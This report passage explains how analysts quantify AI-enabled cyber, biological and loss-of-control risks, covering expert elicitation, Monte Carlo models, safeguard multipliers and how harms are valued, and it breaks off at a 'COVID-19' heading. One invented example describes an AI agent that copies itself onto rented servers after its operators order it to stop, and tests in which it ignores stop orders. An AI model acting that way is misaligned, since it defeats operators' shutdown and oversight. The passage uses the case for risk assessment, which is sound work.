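SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed a procedure called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. For each factor and each level of AI ability, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Experienced forecasters then led a discussion of the answers, after which everyone estimated again in private.

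With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to give 50 sets of answers per scenario in each round, so the nine experts covered only ransomware against small and medium firms. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers simulated experts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates and reasons in five professional roles, such as threat-intelligence analyst and malware specialist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also set the Cybench mark whose danger it was estimating. One cybersecurity expert then checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

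The human experts disagreed most about things that have little to do with hacking skill. Some thought the need for a deposit and a reputation, which AI can't supply, keeps people out of the ransomware business. Others expected newcomers to manage without the established suppliers. The experts also disagreed about the number of attempts, with some pointing to the technical work that AI could speed up and others to the police attention that more attacks would bring.

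Some experts did not handle uncertainty well. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's should usually give a wide range, since several informed colleagues disagree. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and their distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they had been shown. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI ability.

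Human and simulated experts both made estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium firms. Their probabilities of success were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of groups, the simulated experts' estimates were as much as 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The human estimates also had a longer upper tail, with a mean higher than three-quarters of the sampled values.

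The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI model. This seems illogical, because the instructions said that the more capable model could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have been reacting to how relevant each task was, or that their judgment of its difficulty may have been more accurate than the ranking. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates.

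### Turning estimates into a distribution

The modellers put the estimates into a Bayesian network, because multiplying everybody's best guesses would lose the uncertainty. A Bayesian network is a diagram of quantities joined by arrows, in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities whose arrows lead to it. Here the arrows start from the two benchmarks. When the user sets the hardest task that an AI model can solve, every factor switches to the experts' estimates for that level of ability.

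Jackson and colleagues value such networks because they show how later stages of an attack depend on earlier ones, and because users can update them with new evidence, such as test results or incidents. But a larger network needs many more estimates, and experts find it hard to give reliable ones. SaferAI kept its network simple. Users can calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but they can't pick any two stages and see how success at one changes the odds at the other.

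The computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. For each draw, it picks one expert at random, takes a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the four values. In the invented example, one draw might give 40 groups, five attempts, a 3% success rate and $1.5 million of damage, for a yearly loss of $9 million. The next might give 60 groups, four attempts, 7% and $5 million, for a loss of $84 million. After 100,000 draws, the results show how likely different yearly losses are, given the experts' estimates. Each draw uses only one expert so that if someone expects AI to matter a great deal, or very little, at every stage, those views stay together.

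To draw values, the computer needs a curve for each factor. For quantities, the modellers used a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is:

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose an expert thinks an attack most likely costs $2 million, but could cost as little as $1 million or as much as $9 million. The mean is then $3 million. Using the mean instead of the most likely value would raise the invented baseline from $20 million to $30 million.

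The spread of results reflects uncertainty about the average yearly loss and doesn't include chance variation from year to year. If 5% of the draws exceed $1 billion, the experts' estimates imply a 5% chance that the long-run average is above $1 billion, not that losses will exceed $1 billion in one year out of 20.

### What the nine models found

The simulated experts put the most likely yearly loss from ransomware against small and medium firms at about $103 million with 2025 AI, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For an AI model that solved the hardest benchmark tasks, they put it at $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

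The $103 million figure for the AI of 2025 and the $102 million baseline come from different calculations, so the small gap between them doesn't show that AI added almost nothing. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of every factor, while the $103 million is the most common result of the simulation. That result is much lower than the product of the most likely values would be, because most draws include at least one low value, which pulls the whole product down, while a few draws with high values throughout produce very large totals.

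Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values in the same way as the baseline gives a fairer comparison. The result is about $260 million a year with 2025 AI, two and a half times the baseline, and about $590 million with an AI model that solves the hardest tasks, more than five times the baseline. These are rough figures for one scenario, and the human experts expected much larger increases.

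Across the nine scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the change. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought more attacks would raise the risk of detection. AI didn't consistently favour weak or strong attackers. The largest relative increase with 2025 AI was in invoice fraud by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI already helped with writing personal messages and collecting information about victims.

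The two declines, in espionage and in ransomware against large firms, call for more caution. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but the way they expressed uncertainty also lowered the results, because they often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. In the PERT example, suppose a simulated expert raises the most likely damage from $2 million to $2.2 million but gives a range of only $1.5 million to $3 million. The mean falls from $3 million to about $2.2 million, so AI appears to reduce the damage even though the expert thinks it increases the damage. Murray and colleagues found the same effect on individual factors in several other scenarios, where increases in other factors outweighed it. The overall increases in those scenarios may therefore be too small.

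They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think the results are more useful for showing directions and setting priorities. The US nuclear regulator took a similar position on its own reactor study in 1979. Even comparisons between scenarios need care, because the problem with narrow ranges affected some scenarios more than others and could change their order.

A developer would need to adjust these estimates further before using them to decide on a release. The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and defenders in them do not respond to the new threat. The study also compares a world without useful AI to one where every attacker has full use of it, with no safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get such access. In the invented example, a 30% chance gives an expected loss of 0.7 × $20 million + 0.3 × $90 million,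 or $41 million, so AI adds $21 million instead of $70 million. The baseline for a particular release would also include the effect of AI models already available. If rival models have already raised the loss to $80 million, one more unprotected model that brings it to $90 million adds $10 million.

### Small steps or total damage?

Experts could reach a total much more quickly by examining an AI model, reading everything known about it, and directly estimating how much damage its release would cause in a year. Critics of SaferAI's approach suspect that this would be more accurate than multiplying many small estimates.

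Their main reason is that the factors affect one another. If AI makes an attack very profitable, more criminals will attempt it. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, the easiest victims will already have been hit, and governments may step in. In the invented example, if high profits attract 150 groups instead of 75, the yearly loss rises from $90 million to $180 million. If better defences instead hold the success rate at 4%, the loss is $45 million. These effects change the total much more than an expert's choice between 60% and 65% for one stage of the attack. Someone estimating the total can account for such reactions and also use what they know about the AI model beyond its scores on two benchmarks.

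Supporters of estimating in small steps reply that experts can interpret a question about total damage differently. One may be thinking of a wave of petty fraud and another of a blackout, so their figures would not be comparable. Narrow questions make it more likely that everyone has the same event in mind, and some older research on eliciting probabilities found that they produce better estimates. The steps also show where the added harm comes from, which a single total such as $90 million does not. A developer who knows that most of the added harm comes from new, unskilled attackers may decide to check accounts before granting access.

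Agreement on the small questions can also be misleading. If experts agree on every stage but would give very different totals, the modeller's formula may have left out something they disagree about, such as how quickly companies would respond. The modeller could add links between profits, attacks and defences, but each link needs its own estimate, and experts may be no better at making those.

The results from the ransomware scenario give the critics some support. SaferAI split the probability of success into nine uncertain stages, and the human and simulated experts largely agreed on those. It kept the number of criminal groups as a single question, even though that number produced far more disagreement and depends heavily on profits and policing. Splitting the technical stages further would therefore do little to improve the total risk estimate. It would be more useful to model how criminals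 and defenders react.

The December 2025 study could not settle the question of accuracy, because the experts estimated only the factors. A useful comparison would have one group estimate the steps and another estimate the total for the same attack over the coming year, with everyone explaining their reasoning. Until somebody does this, a direct estimate is a sensible check on a stepwise total. If the two differ by a factor of ten, either the formula leaves out something important or the experts have different attacks in mind.

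### Starting from the limit

SaferAI's method starts with an attack and works towards a loss. Jackson and colleagues, who include several SaferAI researchers, compare it with a second proposal that uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. They consider the two methods' strengths complementary.

Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 5% chance that an AI model adds more than $100 million a year to ransomware losses. A network organised around that threshold would combine benchmark scores, the results of attempts to break the safeguards, and reports of misuse to estimate the probability that the added losses exceed $100 million a year. Users could also run the calculation in reverse to find the benchmark score at which that probability reaches 5%. The developer could then test the model against that score, which would serve as a capability threshold derived from the regulator's risk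 threshold.

In SaferAI's methodology paper, Murray and colleagues hope that their models will eventually support claims such as, with 90% confidence, that an AI model scoring above a given level would cause more than $1 billion in expected damage a year. Such claims depend on the uncertain link between test scores and crime. The human experts' estimates are in some places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates, so a regulator who relied on the human experts could set a much lower maximum score than one who relied on the simulated experts, even if both had chosen the same limit on harm.

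## Models of biological attack and of loss of control

SaferAI's cyber models start with estimates for a world without AI, and experts then estimate how much AI would raise each factor. Ransomware attacks are frequent enough for modellers to count. For a biological attack, the starting estimates are largely a matter of judgement, because no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, and the first to do so might kill ten thousand people or ten million. The method doesn't work for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. This can't happen without AI, so the starting risk is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

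### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled one kind of biological attack for GovAI, a research non-profit. In this scenario, one person or a very small group makes and releases a virus, causing an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. State weapons programmes and agents such as anthrax would need separate models.

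Like the cyber models, the calculation multiplies a series of factors. The first four are the number of people in a group, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. Their product is the rate of attacks. The last two factors are the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, about 20%, and the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million on average.

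Two hypothetical trial results define the AI scenario. In one, 11% of science and engineering graduates can make an influenza virus within three months with AI, compared with 1% without it. In the other, AI helps graduates write an attack plan that judges appointed by the US national security community rate as satisfactory. Righetti assumed that an AI system this capable would also help people other than these graduates, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed.

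| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a known virus, without and with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Able to carry out the rest of the plan | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

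The last row is the product of the rows above it. Righetti's table labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the totals are correct only if that row is the operational success rate, the term used in the accompanying survey.

The last row sums to about 8 attacks per 1,000 years without AI and 57 with it. If one in five becomes an epidemic, the yearly probability rises from 0.16% to 1.14%. Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation gives similar yearly figures of 0.15% without the AI gain (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (range 0.15% to 12.75%). The number of people capable of the attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups whose members are less likely to try.

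The simulation's median estimate rises from about 2,000 deaths a year without the AI gain to 14,000 with it. The ranges extend much further above the medians than below them, from 146 to 35,000 deaths without the gain and from about 1,200 to 305,000 with it, so the means must be higher. If the results follow a lognormal curve, which looks like a symmetrical bell when plotted in powers of ten, each mean is roughly four times its median. The added harm would then be around 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000, so a regulator who wants the expected harm should ask for the mean.

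Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that such an AI model would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's definition says "hundreds of billions" and Righetti's figure is an average over years that mostly have no epidemic. But every epidemic in the risk model kills at least 10,000 people, so each would meet OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths. The added probability of an epidemic, 0.9 percentage points a year or about one extra epidemic every 110 years, is more useful for OpenAI's purposes.

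### Skill matters less than willingness

The imagined trial measures only the graduates' laboratory skill. If their success rate rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the yearly probability in the table rises from 0.16% to 0.47%. The rise to 1.14% also depends on assumed gains for the other two groups and an assumed doubling in the share of graduates and others who would try, so even a perfectly run trial would leave much of the increase to judgement.

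When Righetti changes one input at a time, raising the graduates' success rate to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising the share of graduates who make an attempt to one per million, about 33 times the baseline, increases expected deaths to almost 33,000 a year. Raising both increases them to more than 100,000. Righetti warns that ignoring the link between ability and willingness could lead to a large underestimate.

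Willingness is also among the inputs that analysts know least about. Righetti's range for biologists with PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that the true number of people intending such an attack was above ten a year, over 30 times higher. Databases miss plots that police foiled quietly or plotters abandoned. Attackers' choice of weapon also comes in waves, so a decade with few incidents may be a poor guide to the next.

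Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks at least sets an upper bound on the risk, but this bound is loose. Fifty years without an attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 6%, and both of Righetti's central estimates are far below that. Observing what happens after a release would not help much either, because the chance of ten years without an epidemic is 90% at a yearly risk of 1.05% and 98.5% at a yearly risk of 0.15%.

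The range for the death toll, 100,000 to 10 million, is as wide as the one for willingness. Righetti took it from the record of natural epidemics, whose average death toll depends heavily on how analysts treat a few enormous ones. The death toll matters most in a second scenario, in which AI or another technology also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. In that scenario, the yearly probability rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but the average epidemic kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million, and expected deaths reach 52,000 a year.

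Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the estimates and made their own. In the first scenario, their combined median for the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and for expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Their agreement with the original estimates deserves only modest weight, because they had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered. Their uncertainty grew at each stage of the model, with the group's 90% range spanning about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

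### What novices managed in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger survey, in which participants estimated the total risk directly. The 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical gains in the abilities of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The specialists' median estimate rose from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.5% if an AI model could match the best of several teams of virologists on a written test on laboratory troubleshooting.

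Most participants did not expect an AI model to match those virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implied a fivefold increase in risk. The question became whether a model that does well on a test can also help a beginner do laboratory work.

In 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to test whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes the trial and the forecasts people made before seeing its results. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several LLMs, some with their biological safeguards removed. All three core tasks were completed by 6.6% of the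 internet group and 5.2% of the LLM group.

These percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. On a rough calculation, the LLMs could have lowered the success rate by as much as nine percentage points or raised it by as much as six. Even a six-point gain would be smaller than the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario, though that scenario allows three months and concerns science graduates. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

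The 77 people who forecast the trial had expected a much higher success rate. Their median predictions were 12% with the internet alone and 27% with LLMs as well. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the closest, at 8% and 16%. Knowing how to do the work seems to have made it harder to predict how badly beginners would do, but the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

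Learning the result changed the forecasters' view of the danger much less. Their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their estimates also moved closer together, but some of this may be imitation, because they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result.

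| Source | Event | Starting estimate per year | Estimate after a gain in AI ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic by a lone attacker, at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% if 11% of science graduates can make influenza and AI also helps with planning |
| Forecasting Research Institute, specialists | Epidemic caused by people, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza |
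| Parry and colleagues | Outbreak caused by people, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% before the trial, 0.2% after | 0.7% if 25% of novices with LLMs complete the tasks, against 5% without |

The estimates differ more than they seem to. Parry and colleagues' forecasters roughly doubled their estimate of the risk for a fivefold gain in novices' skill, whereas Righetti's estimate rose sevenfold for an elevenfold gain in the number of capable people. This is partly because the forecasters' event includes laboratory accidents, which don't depend on what novices can do. If accidents and skilled groups account for most of the initial 0.3% risk, the risk from novices has to grow many times over before the total doubles.

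The forecasters expected 7% of novices with LLMs to complete the tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A modeller would learn more from repeating the trial with current AI models than from another survey.

### A rare cyberattack

Some cyberattacks are also too rare to count year by year. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy or lock data. They estimate that the two best-known cases, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively, and think worse versions could have caused $100 billion.

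Their AI scenario assumes that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers working alone could develop the kind of powerful attack code both worms used. It also assumes that anyone can download the AI model and use it without safeguards. Under these assumptions, expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Between 17 and 21 specialists and forecasters answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed most about how willing states are to release worms and how capable middling attackers are.

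Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk both step by step and directly, which bears on the dispute over SaferAI's method. The direct estimates also pointed to a large increase, of about three to five times, which is some reassurance that the steps don't omit any very large factor. But the two sets of estimates aren't independent, because both came from the same survey and the respondents had read an earlier version of the report.

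### Loss of control in bands

Analysts have no past events comparable to computer worms or natural epidemics from which to estimate the risk of loss of control. They also can't calculate it from the failure rates of separate parts, as they do for a nuclear reactor, because a neural network has no such parts.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) follows the nuclear industry in studying pathways from cause to harm, but changes how analysts find and score them. Assessors look for hazards in the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances, meaning what its setting allows it to do. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and consider how the damage might spread through society. They then choose bands for likelihood and severity, each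 typically a power of ten wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A report card combines the results.

According to Murray and colleagues, the framework calculates likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. For loss of control, the second probability can be that the system itself uses the capability against its operators' wishes.

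In an invented case, a company lets an AI agent run its data centre. The agent can write software and plan over several days. It knows how the company monitors its machines, and it has permission to rent servers from other firms. Together, these aspects suggest a hazard: the agent might keep itself running elsewhere after its operators order it to stop. One pathway leads from there to an overload that cuts several hospitals off from their records and kills between 10 and 100 patients. The assessors choose these bands, also invented:

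| Step | Likelihood band |
|---|---|
| The agent is able to keep running elsewhere | 10% to 100% |
| If able, it does so against orders within a year | 0.1% to 1% |
| If it does, patients die before anyone stops it | 1% to 10% |

Multiplying the lower ends of the three likelihood bands gives a probability of one in a million a year, and multiplying the upper ends gives one in a thousand. Each band spans one power of ten, so the result spans three. With the severity band included, expected deaths range from 0.00001 to 0.1 a year. If the assessors take the middle of each likelihood band on a logarithmic scale, they get about one in 30,000, and they might record the band from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Recording that narrower band is a choice, and anyone who reads only the report card should know how much uncertainty it leaves out.

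The bands still show whether new evidence raises or lowers the risk. If the agent ignores the stop order in two of 100 realistic tests, the second band moves up to between 1% and 10%, and the overall likelihood becomes ten times higher. If the company then withdraws the permission to rent servers, the first band might drop to between 1% and 10%, which would cancel the increase. Both conclusions hold whether the original likelihood was one in a million or one in a thousand.

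Adding up many hazards requires more care, because the total may belong in a higher band than any single hazard. If 20 separate hazards each have a chance of between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 a year, the chance that at least one of them happens in a year is between about one in 5,000 and one in 500. Readers would not see this in a report that showed only 20 identical low ratings. Murray and colleagues raise the more practical objection that such a systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

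SaferAI intended its method to eventually cover loss of control, but its researchers have so far taken a more qualitative approach. Cybercrime is also complicated, but they can lay out plausible steps from a hacking skill to a financial loss. Loss of control has no agreed list of stages like MITRE's and no population of attackers to count, so experts would have little to base their estimates on. Touzet and colleagues place banded scoring between description and full quantification. Their example is the UK's National Risk Register, which plots threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact.

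Touzet and colleagues also note that all five mature industries they examined, from nuclear power to finance, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. A guarantee that an agent cannot rent a server would be more useful than a precise estimate of how often it might try. Developers can sometimes guarantee such limits on an agent's permissions, but they can't yet prove much about how the agent itself will behave. Touzet and colleagues want more research on systems that would allow such proofs.

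### Safeguards as a multiplier

Righetti's figures describe AI models without safeguards. To estimate the harm from an actual release, a modeller can multiply the added harm by the share that the safeguards fail to prevent:

$$\text{added harm after safeguards} = \text{added harm without them} \times (1 - \text{effectiveness})$$

If a release would add 12,000 deaths a year without safeguards, safeguards that are 95% effective reduce that to 600. If they are actually 80% effective, the release adds 2,400 deaths, four times as many, because 20% of the harm gets through instead of 5%. A small error matters more when the claimed effectiveness is higher. For example, safeguards that are 98% effective instead of 99% let through twice as much harm.

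The Forecasting Research Institute asked its specialists about the combined effect of two measures. AI companies would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law would require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the specialists' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year without the measures and 0.4% with them. Relative to the baseline of 0.3%, the measures cut the added risk from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, a reduction of almost 90%. A developer can't credit all of that reduction to its own safeguards, because some of it comes from screening DNA orders. Screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, which lowers the baseline as well as the added risk.

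A single percentage for the effect of safeguards can also conceal differences between attackers. Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, while sophisticated ones could probably find a way past. With the figures in Righetti's table, safeguards that remove 90% of the uplift for every group leave an added risk of about 0.1 percentage points a year. If they remove 90% for graduates and others but none for biologists with PhDs, who are the most likely to attempt an attack, twice as much risk remains, about 0.2 points.

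Developers usually learn how well safeguards work by paying testers to attack them. If testers succeed in two of every 100 attempts, the safeguards are 98% effective per attempt, but a person who makes 50 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The multiplier should therefore be the share of attackers who fail, rather than the share of attempts that fail. The share of attackers who fail also depends on whether the developer notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

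Combined safeguards can fail from a common cause, a problem the nuclear analysts also met. If two safeguards each stop 90% of attackers independently, only 1% get past both. But attackers skilled enough to pass the first are probably better than average at passing the second. If the second stops only half of them, 5% get past both. Murray and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with written safety arguments, where high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. If ten independent claims are each 99% certain, there is only about a 90% chance that all of them are true.

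The multiplier also needs its own range, which should include the possibility that the safeguards fail completely, for example because someone steals the AI model's weights. Suppose a developer believes there is a 90% chance that its safeguards are 99% effective and a 10% chance that they soon become useless. Using only the 99% figure gives an estimate of 120 added deaths a year. The probability-weighted average of the two cases is about 1,300, nearly all of it from the case in which the safeguards fail. A limit of 1,000 added deaths a year would therefore allow the release under the first estimate but not under the average.

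## What the harm figure includes and leaves out

Cyber and biological risk models both end by multiplying the number of successful attacks by the harm each one does. The harm per attack is a single number, such as $815,000 for ransomware against a small firm or 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic. Any loss the modeller leaves out of that number is also missing from the total, however accurate the other estimates are.

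### What $815,000 pays for

Murray and colleagues label their ransomware figure a "cost to defenders", which is roughly what an attack costs the victim firm. The larger part, $650,000 for recovery, comes from a survey by the security company Sophos. Sophos asked managers what it had cost their organisation to recover from its most significant ransomware attack, including downtime, staff time, devices, networks and lost opportunity. Firms with 100 to 250 employees gave an average of $638,000 in 2025. Asking about the most significant attack probably raises the average. The costs are also unstable, as the average for firms of all sizes nearly halved between 2024 and 2025.

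| Loss | In the $815,000? |
|---|---|
| Ransom, averaged over victims who pay and victims who refuse | Yes |
| Repairs to devices and networks, and staff time | Yes |
| Business the victim loses during the outage | Yes, by the victim's own estimate |
| Losses of the victim's customers and suppliers | No |
| Harm to people whose data the criminals steal | No |
| Injury, distress or death | No |
| Extra security spending by firms that escaped attack | No |

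Every successful attack in this scenario includes data theft, because the criminals threaten to publish what they have copied. The study lists the breach of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, among the precedents for a related scenario. The extortionist there also blackmailed patients with their therapy notes, and the company's repair costs would be a poor measure of that harm.

The formula also counts damage only when an attack succeeds completely. Of the 2,000 attempts a year in the baseline, about 1,200 get through the first stage and 128 succeed completely, so roughly 1,070 get in but fail later. If each of those cost the victim a hypothetical $50,000 to investigate and clean up, including them would raise the yearly loss from $102 million to about $156 million.

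Some of the costs in the figure would be smaller if it measured losses to society as a whole. A ransom transfers money from a firm to a criminal, and sales that the victim loses may go to a competitor. An economist might therefore subtract part of the $815,000 before adding what it leaves out.

The use of dollars is harder to defend in the two sabotage scenarios. Murray and colleagues describe a power cut with "cascading effects on hospitals, telecoms, and regional manufacturing", caused by attackers who want to damage public trust. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks can cause psychological and physical harm, and even deaths, but use dollars throughout for simplicity and consistency. In their methodology paper, the choice of unit depends on the subject. They do not claim that the method suits diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption.

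### Deaths, life-years and money

ISO/IEC Guide 51 focuses on harm to people, whereas the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives priority to the Guide 51 approach for frontier AI, because the main aim is to protect life and physical integrity. This is a reason to count deaths and injuries directly wherever an attack could cause them.

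A count of deaths is easy to understand, but it ignores injuries and treats a death at 85 like a death at 5. Public health researchers often use healthy life-years instead. One common version, the disability-adjusted life-year, adds the years that people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness or injury, weighted by its severity:

$$\text{healthy years lost} = \text{years lost to early death} + (\text{years with the condition} \times \text{severity weight})$$

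Suppose a hospital outage kills a patient of 40 who would have lived another 40 years and a patient of 85 who would have lived another six. A third patient survives but spends ten years with a disability weighted at 0.3. The loss is 40 + 6 + 3, or 49 healthy years. A count of deaths would be two and would leave out the third patient.

To count deaths and repair bills in the same total, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation defines as what people are willing to pay to reduce risks that could lead to death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021; current web page effective March 2026) gives $14.2 million as the department's official figure for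 analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes grow.

The conversion itself is simple. The two-month hospital outage described earlier caused 80 extra deaths:

$$80 \times \$14.2\text{ million} = \$1.136\text{ billion}$$

In this accounting, one death counts for as much harm as 17 successful ransomware attacks at $815,000 each. If one attack in 100 led to a death, the average damage per attack would rise by $142,000, or 17%. If one in ten did, it would almost triple. Leaving deaths out is therefore reasonable for attacks on furniture shops but not on clinics.

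The value assigned to a death can change a result noticeably. Righetti's biological model equated 12,000 deaths a year with about $100 billion, which implies some $8.3 million per death. At the current value of $14.2 million, the same deaths come to $170 billion. Injuries need values too, and the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) values a serious injury at 10.5% of a death and a critical one at 59.3%. Sixty serious injuries would come to about $89 million at the current value.

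Part of the resistance to this method comes from the name "value of a statistical life", which sounds like the price of a person. The US Environmental Protection Agency once proposed calling it the "value of mortality risk" instead. A deeper objection is that the estimates come from choices about small risks, such as taking a slightly more dangerous job for slightly higher pay. Someone who would pay $142 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of death could not pay the proportional $7.1 million to remove a one in two chance. The method is hardest to justify for the disasters that worry AI developers most, in which many people face a high risk at once.

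Willingness to pay also rises with income, so a modeller who used a separate value for each country would give far less weight to a death in Malawi than to one in Norway. A single value avoids that but no longer matches what people in either country would pay. Whether the value should vary with age is also disputed. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, then withdrew it in February 2026.

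Consent is another problem. A worker who takes a dangerous job gets higher pay, but a patient in a disabled hospital had no say in an AI model's release and may gain nothing from it. Converting deaths to dollars also allows commercial savings to offset them. A safeguard that prevents ten deaths a year but costs AI customers $150 million would fail a purely monetary test, because ten deaths are valued at $142 million. A regulator may accept that result, but can see the trade-off only if the report lists deaths and money separately.

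### Three disasters, counted narrowly and more fully

#### NotPetya

In June 2017, Russian military hackers spread the destructive program NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It displayed a ransom demand for $300 per computer but had no working way to restore the files, and it collected only about $10,000. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. Six of the largest victims, including the drug maker Merck and the shipping company Maersk, reported about $2.3 billion in combined losses.

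A harm factor made up of ransom and recovery costs would have captured most of the losses those six firms reported, but missed the losses of firms that depended on them. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) found that the victims' customers together lost about four times as much profit as the firms the program had hit directly. Rival suppliers probably gained part of what those customers lost, so the customers' losses can't simply be added to the other figures. Still, the finding suggests that the direct victims bore the smaller part of the private cost.

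#### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. A ransomware group broke into it in February 2024, and the company disconnected its systems. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million and estimated its own total cost for the year at about $3.1 billion. SaferAI's categories would cover nearly all of that if the modeller had allowed for a victim this large.

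They would not cover losses to the hospitals and doctors who stopped getting paid. In a survey of almost 1,000 hospitals by the American Hospital Association in March 2024, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion to keep them operating. The loans show the scale of the disruption but don't measure the loss, because most of the missing payments eventually arrived. The lasting costs were interest, staff time, claims that missed their deadlines, and any harm to patients who waited, for which there is no accepted figure.

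#### COVID-19

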